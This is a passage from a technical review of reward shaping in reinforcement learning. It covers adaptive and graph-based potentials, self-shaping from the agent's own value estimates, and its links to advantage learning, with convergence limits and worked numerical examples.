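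The flaw probably matters little in Breakout. The ball is already on its way before a brick breaks, so the reward arrives whatever the paddle does. All actions in that state then have the same potential, so their ranking doesn't change.

The formula has a different weakness in Pong because it compares a running total with the totals of finished games. Suppose all games so far have ended between −21 and −19. When the agent loses the first point of a new game, its total is −1 and the potential is (−1 + 21) / 2 = 10. The shaping rewards around that moment are about ten times as large as the real ones. Badnava and Mozayani also tried giving the agent the true maximum and minimum in advance, which would reduce this potential to about 0.48.

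### Counting visits in good and bad episodes

The adaptive potential function, or APF, gives each state a score according to the kind of episode in which it tends to occur. Chen and Schomaker (2025), in *APF+*, extended this method, which they had introduced with two colleagues in 2021, to games that the agent sees as images. The potential is learned in four steps:

1. The agent stores the states of up to 2,000 finished episodes and ranks the episodes by total reward. The top 20% count as good and the rest as bad.
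2. After each new episode, it draws 64 stored episodes at random, half of them good and half bad.
3. For every state s in this sample, it counts the visits in good and bad episodes and computes the label (N_good − N_bad) / (N_good + N_bad).
4. It trains a small neural network to predict the label from the state. The network's output is Φ(s).

A state with four visits in good episodes and one in bad episodes gets a label of 0.6. A state equally common in both, such as the starting position, gets about 0. Since the network takes only the state as input, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) has the correct form as long as the network stays the same.

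Counting works only if states recur, but two Atari images are rarely identical. Chen and Schomaker therefore compress each image to 260 numbers with a second network, W-Net, which they train beforehand on 30,000 images from random play. The first half of W-Net learns to reconstruct the typical picture, which is mostly background, and the second half learns to reconstruct what the first half missed, such as moving characters. A compressed image that still occurs only once gets a label of 1 or −1, so the potential network has to average over similar images.

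The labels count visits rather than episodes, so if the agent passes through a state once in a good episode and stays there for ten steps in a bad one, that state gets a label of −0.82. To save memory, the agent keeps only the last 1,000 images of each episode. If good episodes run much longer than that and bad ones are short, the stored images of the opening scenes will come mostly from bad episodes, and those scenes will get a low potential. If every episode ends with the same score, the choice of the "good" 20% is arbitrary. Chen and Schomaker left out Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games in which exploration is notoriously hard, because neither their agent nor the baselines learned an effective policy there.

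On the remaining 20 games, they compared the shaped agent with an unshaped version of the same learner, a DQN variant called a dueling network. They trained each agent five times per game, for 30 million frames. In the last third of training, the shaped agent did better in 14 games and worse in 3, with no clear difference in the other 3. In the first third, it did better in 8 and worse in 1. The researchers say that the potential can mislead the agent early on, when there are too few episodes to learn from. In Berzerk and Frostbite, though, the shaped agent was ahead at first and behind at the end.

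The individual comparisons are weaker than they look. Some have p-values below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which five runs could not produce unless the test treated episodes from the same run as independent. The count across games is better evidence. Chen and Schomaker give a p-value of 0.021 for 14 wins in 20 games, but that is the probability of 15 or more wins by chance. The probability of 14 or more is 0.058. Such tests usually leave out ties, and without the three ties here, the probability of 14 or more wins in the other 17 games is about 0.006, so the method probably helps on games like these.

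How much shaping from past episodes helps depends on how well the agent recognises similar situations. With an existing image encoder in place of W-Net, the shaped agent did better than the unshaped one in 11 games and worse in 8. With selected facts read directly from the game's memory, such as the position of the ball, it did better in 14 and worse in 4.

Chen, Schomaker and Cruz (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Continuous Robotic Reaching Tasks*, applied APF to a robot arm that had to reach a target. They counted visits to 10-centimetre cells of space and treated the better half of episodes as good. Over 20 simulated runs, the shaped agent learned faster and more reliably than the same algorithm without shaping.

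However, the shaping reward in their algorithm is Φ(s') − Φ(s), without γ. With their discount factor of 0.99, this equals the correct form plus 0.01Φ(s'), a small bonus for being in a state with a high potential. The bonus is harmless in this task, because it is at most about 0.01 per step and the penalty for a step near the target is 0.5. In a task without step penalties, an agent could stay forever in a state with a potential of 1 and collect a discounted total of 1 from this bonus, as much as the reward for reaching the target.

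### Spreading reward along observed moves

APF labels every state in an episode by how the whole episode ended. *Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Klissarov and Precup, 2020) starts from the states where rewards occurred and spreads that information to their neighbours. It treats states as points in a graph and links two states when the agent has moved from one to the other. A graph convolutional network, which computes each point's output partly from its neighbours' features, then learns the potential by reducing the sum of two errors.

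The first error applies to the first and last states of an episode and to every state with a nonzero reward. It is small when the output matches the reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second is the sum, over all linked pairs of states v and w, of

(Φ(v) − Φ(w))²

This term pulls the potentials of neighbouring states together, so a high potential at a rewarded state raises the potentials of the states that lead to it. It ignores the direction of transitions, so if the agent can drop from a ledge but cannot climb back, the term still pulls the potentials above and below the ledge together. The whole graph would be too large to process for most tasks, so the network trains on sampled episodes and relies on its learned weights to generalise to other states.

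Klissarov and Precup then mix the unshaped and shaped action values, with a weight w on the unshaped ones. Since the shaped value is Q(s,a) − Φ(s), the mixture is

Q(s,a) − (1 − w)Φ(s)

In the Atari experiments, w is 0.9, which leaves only a tenth of the potential. Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state changes how noisy a policy-gradient learner's updates are, but not their average. With exact action values, the potential could therefore help only by reducing that noise.

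Shaping can do more when the estimates are bootstrapped. In one experiment, the choice was between a reward of 0.1 after 2 steps and a reward of 10 after 400 steps. The time needed to learn the right choice was almost constant with shaping, but without it depended on how far ahead the learning targets looked. This difference disappeared when the targets used the full return and no bootstrapping.

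On three navigation tasks seen through a simulated camera, Klissarov and Precup's agent scored almost twice as much as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the same policy-gradient algorithm without shaping. It also improved on PPO in most of 20 Atari games, with 10 runs per game, and in most of a set of simulated movement tasks where rewards arrived only every 20 steps. The extra computation slowed the agent modestly on Atari, from PPO's 1,126 frames per second to 1,054. They stress that their method isn't meant to improve exploration, because the network has nothing to spread until the agent has found a reward. *Graph convolutional recurrent networks for reward shaping in reinforcement learning* (2022) later added actions to the potential and reports faster learning and higher rewards than Klissarov and Precup's method in most games tested.

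A graph can also supply potentials without a neural network. *RewardFlow* has a language-model agent attempt the same task several times, then merges matching states from all the attempts into one directed graph. A state that is d moves from the nearest observed success gets a potential of γᵈ, and a state with no known route to success gets 0. The method scores each action by the change in potential, again without multiplying the next state's potential by γ. Omitting this factor doesn't change the ranking of actions here, because the method only compares actions taken from the same state.

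In a set of simulated household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 62.8% of the time with this method, compared with 50.0% for a standard method that gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

### A good state with three failures

All of these scores depend on what the agent happened to do after it reached a state. Suppose state X is two moves from a goal worth 1, so with γ = 0.9 its true value is 0.9. Early in training, the agent passes through X in three episodes and fails each time. In one of them, it moves from X to Y, which is next to the goal, and then turns away.

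The table shows how X would score after these failures and after one more episode. The two APF columns give the average label over many random samples, assuming that the agent has stored many other episodes, that the failures count as bad and that the success counts as good.

| Episodes | Average return from X | APF, best half good | APF+, best 20% good | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three failures through X | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
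| The same, plus a success through Y that misses X | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.81 |
| The same three, plus a success through X | 0.225 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

The graph needs the least new evidence. It already contains the move from X to Y, which can be joined to the final move of a later episode that never visited X. The other methods need a successful episode that passes through X. APF+ then recovers faster than the version used for the robot arm because it samples equal numbers of good and bad episodes. Bad episodes are four times as common, so each visit in a good episode counts four times as much as a visit in a bad one.

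The low scores may come from two errors. The first is bad luck. If the agent currently reaches the goal from X once in ten attempts, three attempts in a row will all fail 73% of the time. More episodes through X would correct this, but even if every success took the shortest route, the average return would settle at about 0.09, far below 0.9. The second error, which accounts for the remaining gap, comes from the agent's weak policy. Closing that gap requires episodes in which the agent tries other actions after reaching X, not more episodes with the same policy.

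The potential makes such episodes less likely. If X has a potential of −1, stepping there from a state with a potential of 0 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9. The graph method penalizes failure less, because a state that has only led to failure gets the same potential as one whose outcome is unknown. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), which also pools episodes into a graph, sets the graph-based score of an action to 0 if its state appears only once in the collected episodes, so a single unlucky visit doesn't count against the action in that part of the score.

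Graphs can also overestimate potentials. If the agent got from X to Y through a slip that happens once in a hundred tries, X still gets a potential of 0.81, as if the move were reliable. *RewardFlow*'s analysis confirms that potentials from a complete graph can exceed the true values when moves have random outcomes. Further episodes will fill in missing routes but won't correct this overestimate, because the potential depends on whether a move has ever occurred, not how often.

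## What changes when the potential is the agent's current value estimate?

Self-shaping uses the agent's existing value estimates as its potential. In Bahrpeyma's survey, more families of adaptive reward methods rely on the agent's own estimates than on any other source. Each guarantee for these methods covers one particular construction. A few lines of algebra show most of what the loop does in self-shaping.

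### The self-shaped target

After each update, the agent recomputes the potential Φ(s) = ηV(s), where V(s) = max Q(s,a). The shaping reward for a step from s to s' is then γηV(s') − ηV(s). Q-learning adds γV(s') to the reward, so the full target is

r − ηV(s) + γ(1+η)V(s')

With η = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. With a positive η, the next state's value counts for more, and the agent subtracts part of the value of the state it leaves. Adamczyk and colleagues point out that this requires changing only one line of code in existing value-based algorithms. If actions are continuous, like the torque on a pendulum, the agent can't compare them all to find the maximum, so their version for such tasks uses the estimated value of the action the policy currently picks.

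### Where the estimates end up

Suppose the estimates have stopped changing, so that each one equals its average target:

Q(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ(1+η)V(s') ] − ηV(s)

Now take the maximum over actions on both sides. The left side becomes V(s). On the right, ηV(s) is the same for every action, so it stays outside the maximum and can move to the left:

(1+η)V(s) = max over a of the expected value of [ r + γ(1+η)V(s') ]

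This is the Bellman equation of the unshaped task, with (1+η)V where V would normally be. Its only solution is V₀, the optimal value function of the unshaped task. So (1+η)V = V₀, and with Q₀ for the optimal action values of the unshaped task,

V = V₀/(1+η)

Φ = ηV₀/(1+η)

Q = Q₀ − ηV₀/(1+η)

The last line subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, so the greedy policy is the same as in the unshaped task.

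Adamczyk and colleagues state the potential as V₀/(1+η) in their theorem, but their proof ends with ηV₀/(1+η), which is correct. When η = 0 there is no shaping, so the potential has to be 0, but the theorem's formula gives V₀. The proof's formula also follows from the 1999 theorem, which shows that a potential Φ lowers the optimal values to V₀ − Φ. Self-shaping requires Φ to be η times those lowered values, and solving Φ = η(V₀ − Φ) gives ηV₀/(1+η).

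For the small task with states A and B and γ = 0.9, the results are:

| | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(A) | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| V(B) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Φ(A) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Φ(B) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Q for staying at A | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.135 |
| Q for going back from B to A | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

In the earlier run with η = 1, the estimates for A and B stopped at 0.45 and 0.5, the values predicted in the table. The action gaps are 0.09 at A and 0.19 at B in every column. As η grows, the agent's estimates shrink towards zero and the potential approaches V₀, which Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using as the potential. It doesn't reach V₀ at any finite η, but at η = 3 it is already three quarters of V₀.

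All this assumes that the estimates stop changing. Adamczyk and colleagues proved this happens for η between −1 and (1−γ)/(1+γ), a far narrower range than they tried in experiments.

### Why a fixed potential can't do the same

In the small task, no fixed potential could produce the same updates as self-shaping. If one could, Wiewiora's equivalence would apply and self-shaping would be only a choice of starting table. Two agents with identical tables make identical updates only if they get the same shaping rewards, and a fixed potential always gives the same reward for the same move. With self-shaping, the shaping reward for moving from A to B was 0 on the first pass, 0.45 on the second and 0 on the third.

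Adamczyk and colleagues give a general argument by comparing two updates in a row. A fixed potential would have to equal η times the old estimates to match one update and η times the new ones to match the next. They trace the mismatch to the term

γη [ V_new(s') − V_old(s') ]

In the small task, the estimate for B rose by 0.5 on the first pass. With η = 1, this term is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which equals the bonus for moving to B on the second pass. The term goes to zero as the estimates settle, so late in training self-shaping behaves much like shaping with the fixed potential ηV₀/(1+η).

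### For state values, only the scale changes

TD(0) is the simplest bootstrapped method for learning how good each state is under the current policy. It moves V(s) a little towards r + γV(s') after every step. With self-shaping, the update becomes

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γηV(s') − ηV(s) + γV(s') − V(s) ]

Both V(s') and V(s) now appear 1+η times, so the factor comes out:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(1+η) [ r/(1+η) + γV(s') − V(s) ]

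This is plain TD(0) with a learning rate of α(1+η) and a reward of r/(1+η). The match holds for every update, not just on average. It also holds for a neural network, because the same factor multiplies the gradient.

Adamczyk and colleagues took this proof technique from *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020), which shows that TD(0) with a lower discount factor makes the same updates as TD(0) with a higher discount factor, a rescaled reward and learning rate, and a penalty on large values. The penalty is needed there because the terms in V(s') and V(s) scale differently. Self-shaping scales both terms equally, so it needs no penalty.

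This explains all of the speed-up in the small task. An unshaped agent with α = 1 and a reward of 0.5 at the goal gets the same estimates as the self-shaped agent: 0.5 for B on the first pass and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for A on the second.

Self-shaping therefore adds no information about the task. A coarse model can provide information about a distant reward to states that the fine learner's estimates haven't reached yet, but here the potential contains only what V already contains. For state values, the designer could get the same result by raising the learning rate, though a higher rate also makes the estimates more sensitive to random variation in the rewards. In a table, the starting values also have more influence. Multiplying the update by 1+η shows that (1+η)V follows ordinary TD(0) on the original rewards, so with η = 3, a starting value of 1 acts like a starting value of 4.

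The comparison is slightly different for neural networks, because optimisers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of a constant factor like 1+η. The values are still smaller, so a network that starts near zero has less far to go to reach them.

### What is left over in Q-learning

The same algebra doesn't come out as cleanly for Q-learning. Its correction is

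α [ r − ηV(s) + γ(1+η)V(s') − Q(s,a) ]

Here the estimate that the agent updates is Q(s,a), but the potential it subtracts comes from V(s), the highest estimate in that state. Taking out the factor 1+η as before gives

α(1+η) [ r/(1+η) + γV(s') − Q(s,a) + η/(1+η) × (Q(s,a) − V(s)) ]

We can check this by multiplying the terms in Q(s,a) and V(s) by 1+η. This gives −(1+η)Q(s,a) + ηQ(s,a) − ηV(s), which simplifies to −Q(s,a) − ηV(s), as in the original correction.

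Self-shaped Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning with a new learning rate, a new reward scale and one extra term. The extra term is proportional to Q(s,a) − V(s), the agent's current estimate of the action's advantage. This estimate is 0 for the action with the highest Q-value and negative for actions with lower ones. When η is positive, the extra term therefore lowers the Q-values of the other actions and has no effect on the highest.

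Adamczyk and colleagues call this ℓ2-regularisation of the advantage function, which usually means penalising the square of a quantity to pull it towards zero. But in the last line of their proof, the gradient of the squared advantage has a plus sign, so each update moves the network towards larger squared advantages and favours bigger differences between actions. The term would be a penalty if η were negative, and the researchers found that negative values made performance worse in every setting they tried with neural networks. This fits the corrected sign, though a negative η also changes the scale of the rewards and the learning rate.

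As the push on a worse action lowers Q(s,a), the ordinary part of the correction pulls it back up more strongly. The two balance when the gap to the best action is V₀ − Q₀, the same as in the unshaped task. Dividing all rewards by 1+η would by itself divide the gaps by 1+η too, but the extra term restores them to their original size. The gaps are therefore wider only relative to the action values, which are smaller. At A, the gap is 10% of the best value without shaping and 20% with η = 1.

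Whether this helps depends on the kind of error in the estimates. Suppose the estimate for moving to B is 6% too low and the one for staying at A is 6% too high. Without shaping, the estimates are 0.846 and 0.859, so the agent stays. With η = 1, they are 0.423 and 0.382, so it moves. But if the errors are a fixed 0.05 in the same directions, the agent chooses wrongly in both cases, because the errors total 0.10 and the true values differ by only 0.09 with or without shaping.

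### The same term in advantage learning

The extra term is older than self-shaping. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, studied an update that replaces each Q(s,a) with

expected value of [ r + γV(s') ] − β [ V(s) − Q(s,a) ]

where β is at least 0 and below 1. They adapted it from advantage learning, a method for continuous-time control that they trace to Baird (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning Through Gradient Descent*.

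Bellemare and colleagues wanted wider gaps because an agent may repeat its mistakes. In the small task, Q₀ for staying at A is 0.81, which assumes that the agent wastes one step and then heads for the goal. But an agent whose estimates make it stay once will probably stay again, since it is in the same state with much the same estimates. If it always stays, it gets no reward, and the gap of 0.09 greatly understates its loss. Bellemare and colleagues first propose an operator that assumes the agent will repeat any action that leads back to the same state. This operator would value staying at A at 0 and widen the gap to 0.9. Advantage learning widens gaps without having to recognise when a state repeats.

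Self-shaped Q-learning is a sampled version of advantage learning with these substitutions:

- β = η/(1+η)
- the reward is r/(1+η)
- the learning rate is α(1+η)

An η of 1 corresponds to a β of 0.5, and an η of 3 to a β of 0.75. Every η of 0 or more gives a β in the range covered by a proof from Bellemare and colleagues. They proved that repeated exact updates lead to the optimal state values and leave no action gap smaller than in the original task. Their proof applies to self-shaping only when the agent updates every entry with its exact average target and α(1+η) = 1. With a larger α, the shaped agent takes larger steps than the proof covers.

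Baird's original operator is an even closer match. It has a constant K in place of β and computes

(1/K) × [ expected value of (r + γV(s')) − (1−K)V(s) ]

With K = 1/(1+η) and a reward of r/(1+η), this equals the average self-shaped target, r − ηV(s) + γ(1+η)V(s'). Bellemare and colleagues prefer their own form, which omits the multiplication by 1/K, because they believe it is more stable. The two operators move an estimate in the same direction, but Baird's moves it 1/K = 1+η times as far. Adamczyk and colleagues cite neither work, so the connection is based only on the algebra.

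The effect on worse actions is as intended only if the agent has identified the best action. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) assumes this when it describes the ideal case, in which the operator lowers the values of suboptimal actions and keeps that of the optimal one. Early in training, the highest estimate may belong to the wrong action. Suppose η = 1 and the estimates at A are 0.4 for staying and 0.2 for moving to B, whose value is 0.5. The ordinary part of the correction for moving is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. The extra term subtracts 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1, which leaves 0.15. The estimate for moving, the right action, still rises, but by less for a given step size. Bellemare and colleagues prove that with exact updates, such a setback to the best action is temporary.

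The extra term can improve results without any shaping. When Bellemare and colleagues added it to DQN, the resulting advantage learning agent did significantly better than DQN on 37 of 60 Atari games and worse on one. So if a self-shaped agent beats plain DQN, more frequent rewards may not be the reason. Comparing the self-shaped agent with advantage learning at the matching β, reward scale and learning rate would be more informative, as would comparing it with related methods such as Munchausen reinforcement learning. That method adds the scaled logarithm of the chosen action's probability to the reward. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) connects it to advantage learning.

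### Which network supplies the potential?

DQN keeps two copies of its value network. The online network changes with every update, and the target network is an older copy that supplies V(s') for the learning targets. Adamczyk and colleagues found that computing the potential from the online network worked far better, even though the target network changes less often and so would give a steadier potential. By contrast, Bellemare and colleagues had found that their correction term worked worse when they computed it from the online network.

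These findings may not conflict, because the choice of network changes different things in the two methods. In self-shaping, the potential also affects the value of the next state. If the potential comes from the online network, V(s') in the rescaled update becomes a mixture:

[ V_target(s') + ηV_online(s') ] / (1+η)

With η = 2, two thirds of the next-state value in the update target comes from the online network and one third from the target network. In the Atari experiments by Adamczyk and colleagues, the agent refreshed the target network every 1,000 steps, so new information reaches the update sooner with this mixture. In advantage learning, V(s') always came from the target network, and only the correction term changed.

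Taking the potential from the target network also distorts the extra term. It becomes η/(1+η) times Q_online(s,a) − V_target(s), which compares a current estimate with an older one. Suppose the best action's estimate has risen from 0.4 to 0.6 since the last copy, and a worse action is now at 0.5. The difference for the worse action is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the term pushes its estimate up. Both effects follow from the algebra, but neither group ran an experiment that separates them.

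### In policy gradients, the potential becomes a baseline

In the Monte Carlo version of policy-gradient learning, the agent finishes an episode and then changes its policy, for each step t, in proportion to

G_t × ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

G_t is the return from step t onwards, and the gradient ∇log π(a_t|s_t) points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. G_t involves no bootstrapping because it contains only rewards the agent received.

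If we add shaping with Φ = V and keep V fixed until the episode ends, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, as in the 1999 proof, and the shaped return is G_t − V(s_t). The subtracted V(s_t) is called a baseline. Like Klissarov and Precup's graph-based potential, it changes how noisy the updates are but not their average. For a given state, the average of V(s)∇log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is V(s) times the gradient of the sum of all action probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1.

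Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and a single parameter controls the choice. The gradient is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. If the returns are 11 and 10, the updates are 5.5 and −5, which average 0.25. The agent needs many samples to estimate this average because the individual updates are so much larger. With a baseline of 10.5, both updates are 0.25.

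*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies this result to language models. It uses the log-probability a fine-tuned model gives each token as a reward. This reward differs from an underlying task reward by the change in V from one step to the next. The policy gradient is therefore the same on average, and the reward already includes the baseline, without a separate value network.

Self-shaping is redundant for an agent that already learns a baseline. Suppose the agent adds a potential of ηV and trains the baseline on the shaped returns. If V is accurate, the baseline converges to V − ηV, so the potential and the baseline together subtract V, as the baseline alone would without shaping.

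Shaping has a larger effect when the agent cuts the returns short. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run. They scored each action by the sum of the shaped rewards r + γV(s') − V(s) that follow it, discounted by γλ per step instead of γ, with λ between 0 and 1. They describe this as reward shaping with V as the potential, followed by a steeper discount.

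With λ = 1, the potentials cancel and V is only a baseline. With a lower λ, they cancel only partly, and the value of the state that the agent reaches l steps later keeps a weight of γ(1−λ)(γλ)^(l−1). These values stand in for the later rewards that the steeper discount shrinks. This makes the scores less noisy, but errors in V can now change which action looks best. Suppose V(A) is correct at 0.9 and V(B) is too low, at 0.5. With λ = 0, moving to B scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45 and staying scores −0.09, so the agent learns to stay. With λ = 1, going straight to the goal scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and staying for one step first scores 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, whatever the estimate for B. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because lowering λ introduces far less bias than lowering γ does when V is reasonably accurate.

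In this method, V learns from the task's own rewards and only the policy learns from the shaped ones, so the potential doesn't enter the targets for V. In self-shaped Q-learning, by contrast, the same table or network chooses the actions, supplies the potential and learns from the shaped rewards.

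## When does the loop between values and rewards settle, and when does it diverge?

In the small task with states A and B, the self-shaped estimates settled after two passes, with η = 1 and γ = 0.9. The convergence proof by Adamczyk and colleagues covers only η up to 0.053 at that discount factor. The proof has to hold for every task, and it assumes that each update replaces the old estimates completely, whereas each update in the small task moved them only halfway to their new values.

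### The contraction proof

A contraction is an update that brings any two tables of estimates closer by a fixed factor below one. Repeating it always leads to the same final table. To check whether self-shaping has this property, take two tables whose entries differ by at most d, and replace every entry in both with its exact average target:

r − ηV(s) + γ(1+η) × expected V(s')

The reward r is the same for both tables, so it cancels when we subtract one target from the other. V(s) is the highest entry in state s. If no entry differs by more than d, the highest entries can't either. The V(s) terms therefore contribute a difference of at most |η|d, and the V(s') terms at most γ|1+η|d. The new tables differ by at most

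(|η| + γ|1+η|) d

The update is a contraction if the factor in brackets is below one. For a positive η, this means η + γ + γη < 1. For an η between −1 and 0, the factor is γ + |η|(1−γ), which is always below one. At −1 and beyond, |η| alone is already too large. The full range is

−1 < η < (1−γ)/(1+γ)

The upper limit is about 0.111 at γ = 0.8 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Adamczyk and colleagues used γ = 0.99 on Atari and tried values up to 10, about 2,000 times that limit.

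The guaranteed factor is lowest at η = 0, where it equals γ. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect self-shaping to be faster than ordinary learning.

The same limit appears in work that doesn't involve shaping. In *A First-Order Approach To Accelerated Value Iteration*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2019) proved that value iteration with an adjustable step size c converges for c between 0 and 2/(1+γ). Each update moves a state's value by c times its distance to the Bellman target. With exact updates of the whole table, (1+η)V follows this rule with c = 1+η, which gives the same upper limit for η. A positive η therefore makes the values overshoot their targets. They also note that convergence may be faster than the proof guarantees, because the proof adds up several worst cases that need not occur together.

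### A cycle where the estimates diverge

These worst cases do coincide in a cycle of two states. Suppose X always leads to Y, Y always leads to X, and there are no rewards, so both values should be 0. With γ = 0.8 and η = 0.3, nearly three times the proven limit, the update for X is

V(X) ← −0.3V(X) + 1.04V(Y)

The update for Y is the same with X and Y swapped. If the estimates start at 1 and 0 and the agent replaces both at once, they go to −0.3 and 1.04, then to 1.17 and −0.62. Each update multiplies the difference between them by −1.34, so the estimates swing further apart without end. Their sum shrinks because each update multiplies it by 0.74.

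With a step size of α = 0.1, each estimate moves only a tenth of the way to its target. Each update now multiplies the difference between the two estimates by 0.766 and their sum by 0.974, so both estimates settle at 0.

### How the limit depends on the step size

The cycle is a case of a more general calculation. It assumes a fixed policy, a table with one value per state, and simultaneous updates of all states towards their exact average targets. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the policy leads from each state to each other state. Subtracting the final values from both sides of the self-shaped TD(0) update removes the rewards and leaves the errors e:

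e ← [ I − α(1+η)(I − γP) ] e

Here I is the identity matrix. The errors vanish if all eigenvalues of the matrix in square brackets have a size below one. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies one particular pattern of errors. For each eigenvalue λ of P, the matrix in brackets has the eigenvalue

1 − α(1+η)(1 − γλ)

No eigenvalue of P is larger than one in size. The most demanding case is λ = −1, where errors in successive states have opposite signs, as in the cycle. The errors vanish for every possible P if η is above −1 and

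η < 2/(α(1+γ)) − 1

| Step size α | Limit at γ = 0.8 | Limit at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.05 |

This equals the proven limit at α = 1. In the small task, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.1, so it makes sense that η = 1 worked. The lower limit of −1 doesn't depend on the step size, because below it the update moves the values away from their targets.

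The calculation is less informative about an agent that is still improving its policy, since the best action may change between updates. It also leaves out the randomness of individual samples. With α = 0.1 and η = 9, the effective step size α(1+η) is 1, so a single lucky or unlucky outcome can replace everything the agent has learned about a state, and the estimate may keep fluctuating even if its average is stable.

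The order of updates also affects whether the estimates settle. An agent that walks around the cycle updates X, then updates Y using the new value of X. With α = 1 and η = 0.3, the estimates that diverged under simultaneous updates settle under this order. After four rounds from the same starting values, both are within about 0.02 of zero.

### Going past the limit can save time

Adamczyk and colleagues tested the limit on a 7×7 gridworld with sparse rewards and γ = 0.8. They applied the exact self-shaped update to the whole table until no entry changed by more than a millionth, and averaged the number of updates over several random starting tables. The best η was about three times the proven limit and reduced the number of updates by roughly 20%. The ratio of the best η to the limit was similar in other environments and with other discount factors. Because the update used a known model of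 the task, this test measures computation rather than how much experience an agent would need.

The eigenvalues may explain the saving. If all estimates are wrong by the same amount, the relevant λ is 1, and at α = 1 each update multiplies this shared error by γ − η(1−γ). With γ = 0.8, an η of 0.33 lowers the factor from 0.8 to about 0.73. If this were the slowest error to disappear, the agent would need about 28% fewer updates, which is not far from the measured saving. Shaping corrects shared errors faster but causes trouble when neighbouring states have opposite errors.

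*Inexact Policy Iteration Methods for Large-Scale Markov Decision Processes* (2024) examines when such overshooting helps. In regular MDPs, where 1 is the only eigenvalue of P with absolute value 1, some amount of overshooting always beats ordinary value iteration for a fixed policy. In other MDPs there may be no such amount. The two-state cycle is an example, because its eigenvalues are 1 and −1.

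More can be proved when every action has some chance of leaving the agent where it is. Kamanchi, Diddigi and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Successive Over-Relaxation Q-Learning*, studied a method with the target

w[ r + γV(s') ] + (1−w)V(s)

Multiplying all self-shaped Q-values by 1+η gives exactly this method with w = 1+η, including when the agent learns from individual samples. If the probability of staying put is at least p for every state and action, their condition on w becomes

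η ≤ γp/(1−γp)

With γ = 0.8 and p = 0.5, η can be as high as 0.67, six times the general limit. V(s) appears twice in the average target, once with the factor −η and once with the factor γ(1+η)p from the chance of staying. As long as the second factor is at least η, the two partly cancel instead of adding to the worst case. The contraction factor falls to γ − η(1−γ), so the proof implies a speed-up here. On 100 random tasks with ten states and five actions each, Kamanchi and colleagues found that their method learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. But if even one action always moves the agent to a different state, p is zero and the condition allows no positive η.

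They also proved that learning from samples, one entry at a time, converges with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Their argument uses the chance of staying put only to obtain a contraction, so it also works for any η in the range that Adamczyk and colleagues proved.

An agent doesn't usually know p. In *Double Successive Over-Relaxation Q-Learning with an Extension to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shreyas (2024) has the agent count how often it stays put and adjust w during training. The convergence proof for this version assumes the estimates stay bounded, which already rules out the kind of divergence in the cycle. *PID Accelerated Temporal Difference Algorithms* (2024) describes another family of accelerated updates whose best settings depend on the task and the policy. The related value-iteration method tunes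 these settings automatically by reducing the squared gap between the values and their targets. Adamczyk and colleagues also suggest learning η during training, but leave this to future work.

### Updating one action at a time

When the agent updates one action at a time, its ranking of the actions can temporarily reverse. Suppose there is one state with two actions. Action a ends the episode with a reward of 10, and action b ends it with a reward of 9. The target for either action is its reward minus ηV, where V is the higher of the two estimates. With η = 1 and α = 1, alternating updates from zero give:

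| Action updated | Target | Estimate for a | Estimate for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 − 0 | 10 | 0 |
| b | 9 − 10 | 10 | −1 |
| a | 10 − 10 | 0 | −1 |
| b | 9 − 0 | 0 | 9 |

After four updates, the worse action looks better by 9. The rewards differ by only 1, but the agent subtracted 10 from the better action's reward and nothing from the other's. A fixed potential would have lowered both by the same amount.

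If the alternation continues, the preferred action changes several more times before the estimates settle, after 30 updates, at 5 for a and 4 for b. Updating both actions at once keeps the estimates from ever settling. The estimate for a jumps between 10 and 0, and the estimate for b between 9 and −1, but a remains the preferred action because both targets subtract the same V, which keeps a ahead by 1.

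Small step sizes avoid both problems. With α = 0.1 and alternating updates, the estimates after n rounds are 5(1 − 0.8ⁿ) and 4(1 − 0.8ⁿ). Action a has the higher estimate from the start, since V never changes by more than 1 between updates.

But small steps don't help with actions that the agent rarely tries. Suppose V was once too high, at 7, and the estimate for a settled at 10 − 7 = 3. The agent then switches to b, whose estimate settles at 4.5, because 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. A greedy agent would stay with b indefinitely. If the agent tries a again at random, the target for a is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and its estimate can overtake b's. In ordinary Q-learning, the target for a would be 10 whatever the estimate for b, so a correct estimate would stay correct even if the agent didn't try a for a long time.

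### How errors spread

Let e(s) be the error in V(s). For a step from s to s', the error in the target is

γ(1+η)e(s') − ηe(s)

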